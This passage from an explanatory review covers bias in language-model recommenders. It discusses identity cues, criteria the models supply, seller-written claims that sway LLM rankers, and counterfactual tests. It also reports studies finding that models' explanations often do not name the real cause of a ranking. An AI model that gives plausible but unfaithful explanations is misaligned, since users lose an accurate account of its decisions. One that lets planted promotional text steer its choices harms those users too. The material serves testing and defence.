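| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.37 |

Age roles mattered far more than pronouns. The instructions usually narrowed the age gap, but they widened the gender gap in seven of nine cases. The models sometimes overcorrected, for example by recommending mainly news about women to a user described as "her".

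Editing a model's internals can also backfire. When Lu and colleagues suppressed the signal for gender inside one model, the difference between its film lists for women and men rose from 0.36 to 0.76. *FAIDER* (2026) had more success with a method that accounts for fairness as the model picks each item. The method reduced the effect of identity cues and sometimes made recommendations slightly more accurate, which suggests that the model had been choosing stereotyped items people didn't want.

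Some differences in recommendations are acceptable, since a student and a retired person may well want different job advertisements. Prabhune and colleagues suggest that a trait should affect the answer only when the person has offered it as relevant, as when someone mentions their religion to get suitable dietary advice.

### Criteria the model supplies

A short request leaves the model to decide what "best" means. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 17 models to put the better of two similar products in a shopping cart, and gave 30 people the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen:

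| Feature | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher customer rating | 62 | 47 | 5 |
| Lower price | 25 | 33 | 9 |
| Added sales message | 13 | 37 | 10 |

Only the sales message had a statistically significant effect on people. The models applied ratings and prices almost as fixed rules, though both are sensible things to consider. When both products had the same rating, the cheaper one gained 76 points with GPT-5.

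One sentence about the user could override these tendencies. Saying that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the sales messages. But the models also overreacted to such sentences. When one stated a preference for a single feature, the other features had little effect on the ranking. Someone who mentions a tight budget might get the cheapest product even if a slightly more expensive one is much better.

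*Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (Motger, Franch and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 criteria from models' own explanations of how they rank apps. Putting explicit criteria in the prompt changed the recommendations but made them differ more from one model to another.

### Descriptions written for the ranker

Sellers and creators can try to influence the model because they write the text it reads. Monaco and colleagues tested rewrites that added no claims, and these barely helped. Adding claims is more effective. In *Incumbent Advantage*, text that resembled evidence was worth as much as 0.17 extra rating stars, although the product was the same. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that statements about prestige lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro's choices by up to 32.5%.

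Counting how often a model chooses the promoted item can hide how strong the influence is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested six kinds of added text, each of which led a model to choose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. When they raised the product's price until the model chose it only half the time, the increase needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the kind of text.

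Persuasive claims help a seller less when every seller makes them. Chu and Hou found that the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one competitor used persuasive claims, but recovered to 94% when all nine did. Sellers have a reason to keep making these claims even when they no longer help anyone. A platform can limit the problem by checking claims before the ranker reads them, or by having the model extract only the facts relevant to the request. If someone asks for calm town news, those facts are the post's subject, place and tone.

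### Changing one thing at a time

All these influences can be tested in the same way: keep everything fixed, change one detail that shouldn't matter, and rank again. Suppose the profile in the running example also includes "I am 71", which the person added for some other purpose. A filter has already removed post A, the crime report. The request scores might be (all invented):

| Change | D, library | B, bus route | C, quarrel | E, celebrity video | Order |
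|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | D, B, C, E |
| Put a famous newspaper's name on B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B, D, C, E |
| Reword D but keep its facts | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | D, B, C, E |
| Remove "I am 71" | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B, D, C, E |
| Remove "about my town" | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.60 | D, B, E, C |

The newspaper's name moved the bus route to the top, although the person never asked for famous sources. Rewording did not change the order. The person's age had put the library first, perhaps because the model associates older people with libraries. The last change confirms that the ranking still responds to what the person asked for.

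The feed's final order can hide such effects. With the base scores added at a weight of 1, B comes first in each of the first four rows, so a developer who looked only at the feed would find nothing wrong. The influence would still change the order for someone whose behaviour favoured the two posts equally, so it is better to test the request scores as well as the final order.

A fair test needs some precautions:

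- **Control for chance and order.** As in the stability tests, repeat the unchanged prompt, and put each version in the same set of positions.
- **Switch the target.** The famous name should go on D in half the trials. Otherwise, something else about B may affect the result.
- **Leave room to move.** An item already at the top can't rise. Monaco and colleagues chose pages that usually ranked near the middle of the five.
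- **Look for remaining clues.** In that study, models asked to guess the brand still identified it 38% of the time after the researchers had removed every name.

If the name affects the ranking, the developer can hide it from the ranker whenever the request doesn't mention sources. This may not fully work, for the reason given in the last precaution.

### Whether the explanation names the real cause

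An explanation of a ranking can be plausible and accurate without giving the true reason for the order. Suppose a feed shows this explanation: "The library reopening is first because it is calm, local news." That description is accurate, but it also fits the bus route. In the example, the library reopening (D) ranked above the bus route (B) because of the person's age. A true reason is one that changes the order when a tester changes it.

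*FIRE* (2025) found that fluent explanations of recommendations often failed to reflect the system's decision. Checking the facts in an explanation isn't enough, because it can praise a feature that the item has but the person doesn't care about (*Beyond Factual Correctness*, 2026).

Asking a model what would have changed its decision is also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models tended to propose changes large enough to obviously reverse the decision, and had trouble finding small ones that would. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better, but that one prompting method made explanations look more convincing while making them less true. However, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people predict a model's answers to altered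 questions, so they contain some useful information. None of these studies tested recommendations.

There is little direct evidence from recommendation. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o note which features their shopping agents' reasoning mentioned, and these broadly matched the features that had affected choices in the experiments. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the analysis preliminary, and a match on average doesn't show that any particular explanation was true. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) includes a stricter test, covering only four cases, of whether an explanation names the places known in advance to have driven a recommendation. The paper also compares explanations with the reasons consumers gave for their preferences, but a consumer's reasons for liking an item may differ from the factors that determined its ranking.

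User ratings can't show whether an explanation is true, because a false one may be persuasive. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) studied this by including explanations that could not be truthful and asking whether participants would follow the recommendation.

It is safer to find the cause before writing the explanation. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) describes a system that looks for items in a person's history whose removal would push the top recommendation off the list. A language model then writes the explanation from what the system found. In the example, the system would remove each sentence of the profile in turn, find that "I am 71" put the library first, and tell the person. They could then delete the sentence or decide that it should count.

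### Would an ordinary recommender be fairer?

Recommenders that learn from clicks have similar faults. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) explains that these systems have little data on unpopular items and that their methods favour items with many interactions. Popular items then get more exposure and collect more clicks. A new item has no clicks to learn from, but a language model can read its description. A new brand may therefore be better off losing 0.44 places in a language model's ranking than never appearing in a click-based one.

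The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models used without further training often show less popularity bias than traditional recommenders but can amplify stereotypes. In *EchoTrace* (2026), popularity bias rose on all three datasets when language models produced data for another recommender. It stayed level or fell slightly when a model made the recommendations itself, possibly because the model invented some of the items.

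To find out which kind of system is worse, researchers would need to test both on the same people, requests and candidate sets. The people would first rate the candidates with the sources hidden. The researchers could then measure how many places a famous source gains among posts that a person rated equally, under the base score, the language model and the two combined. They would also have to report each system's accuracy.

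Group bias needs a different measure, because adding "I am 71" to a profile can't affect a recommender that never reads the profile, even if it has inferred the person's age from clicks. The researchers should compare how well each system serves real older and younger users. A system might do better on one measure and worse on the other. For example, the language model might move famous newspapers up half a place, compared with two places for the base score, but serve older readers less well.
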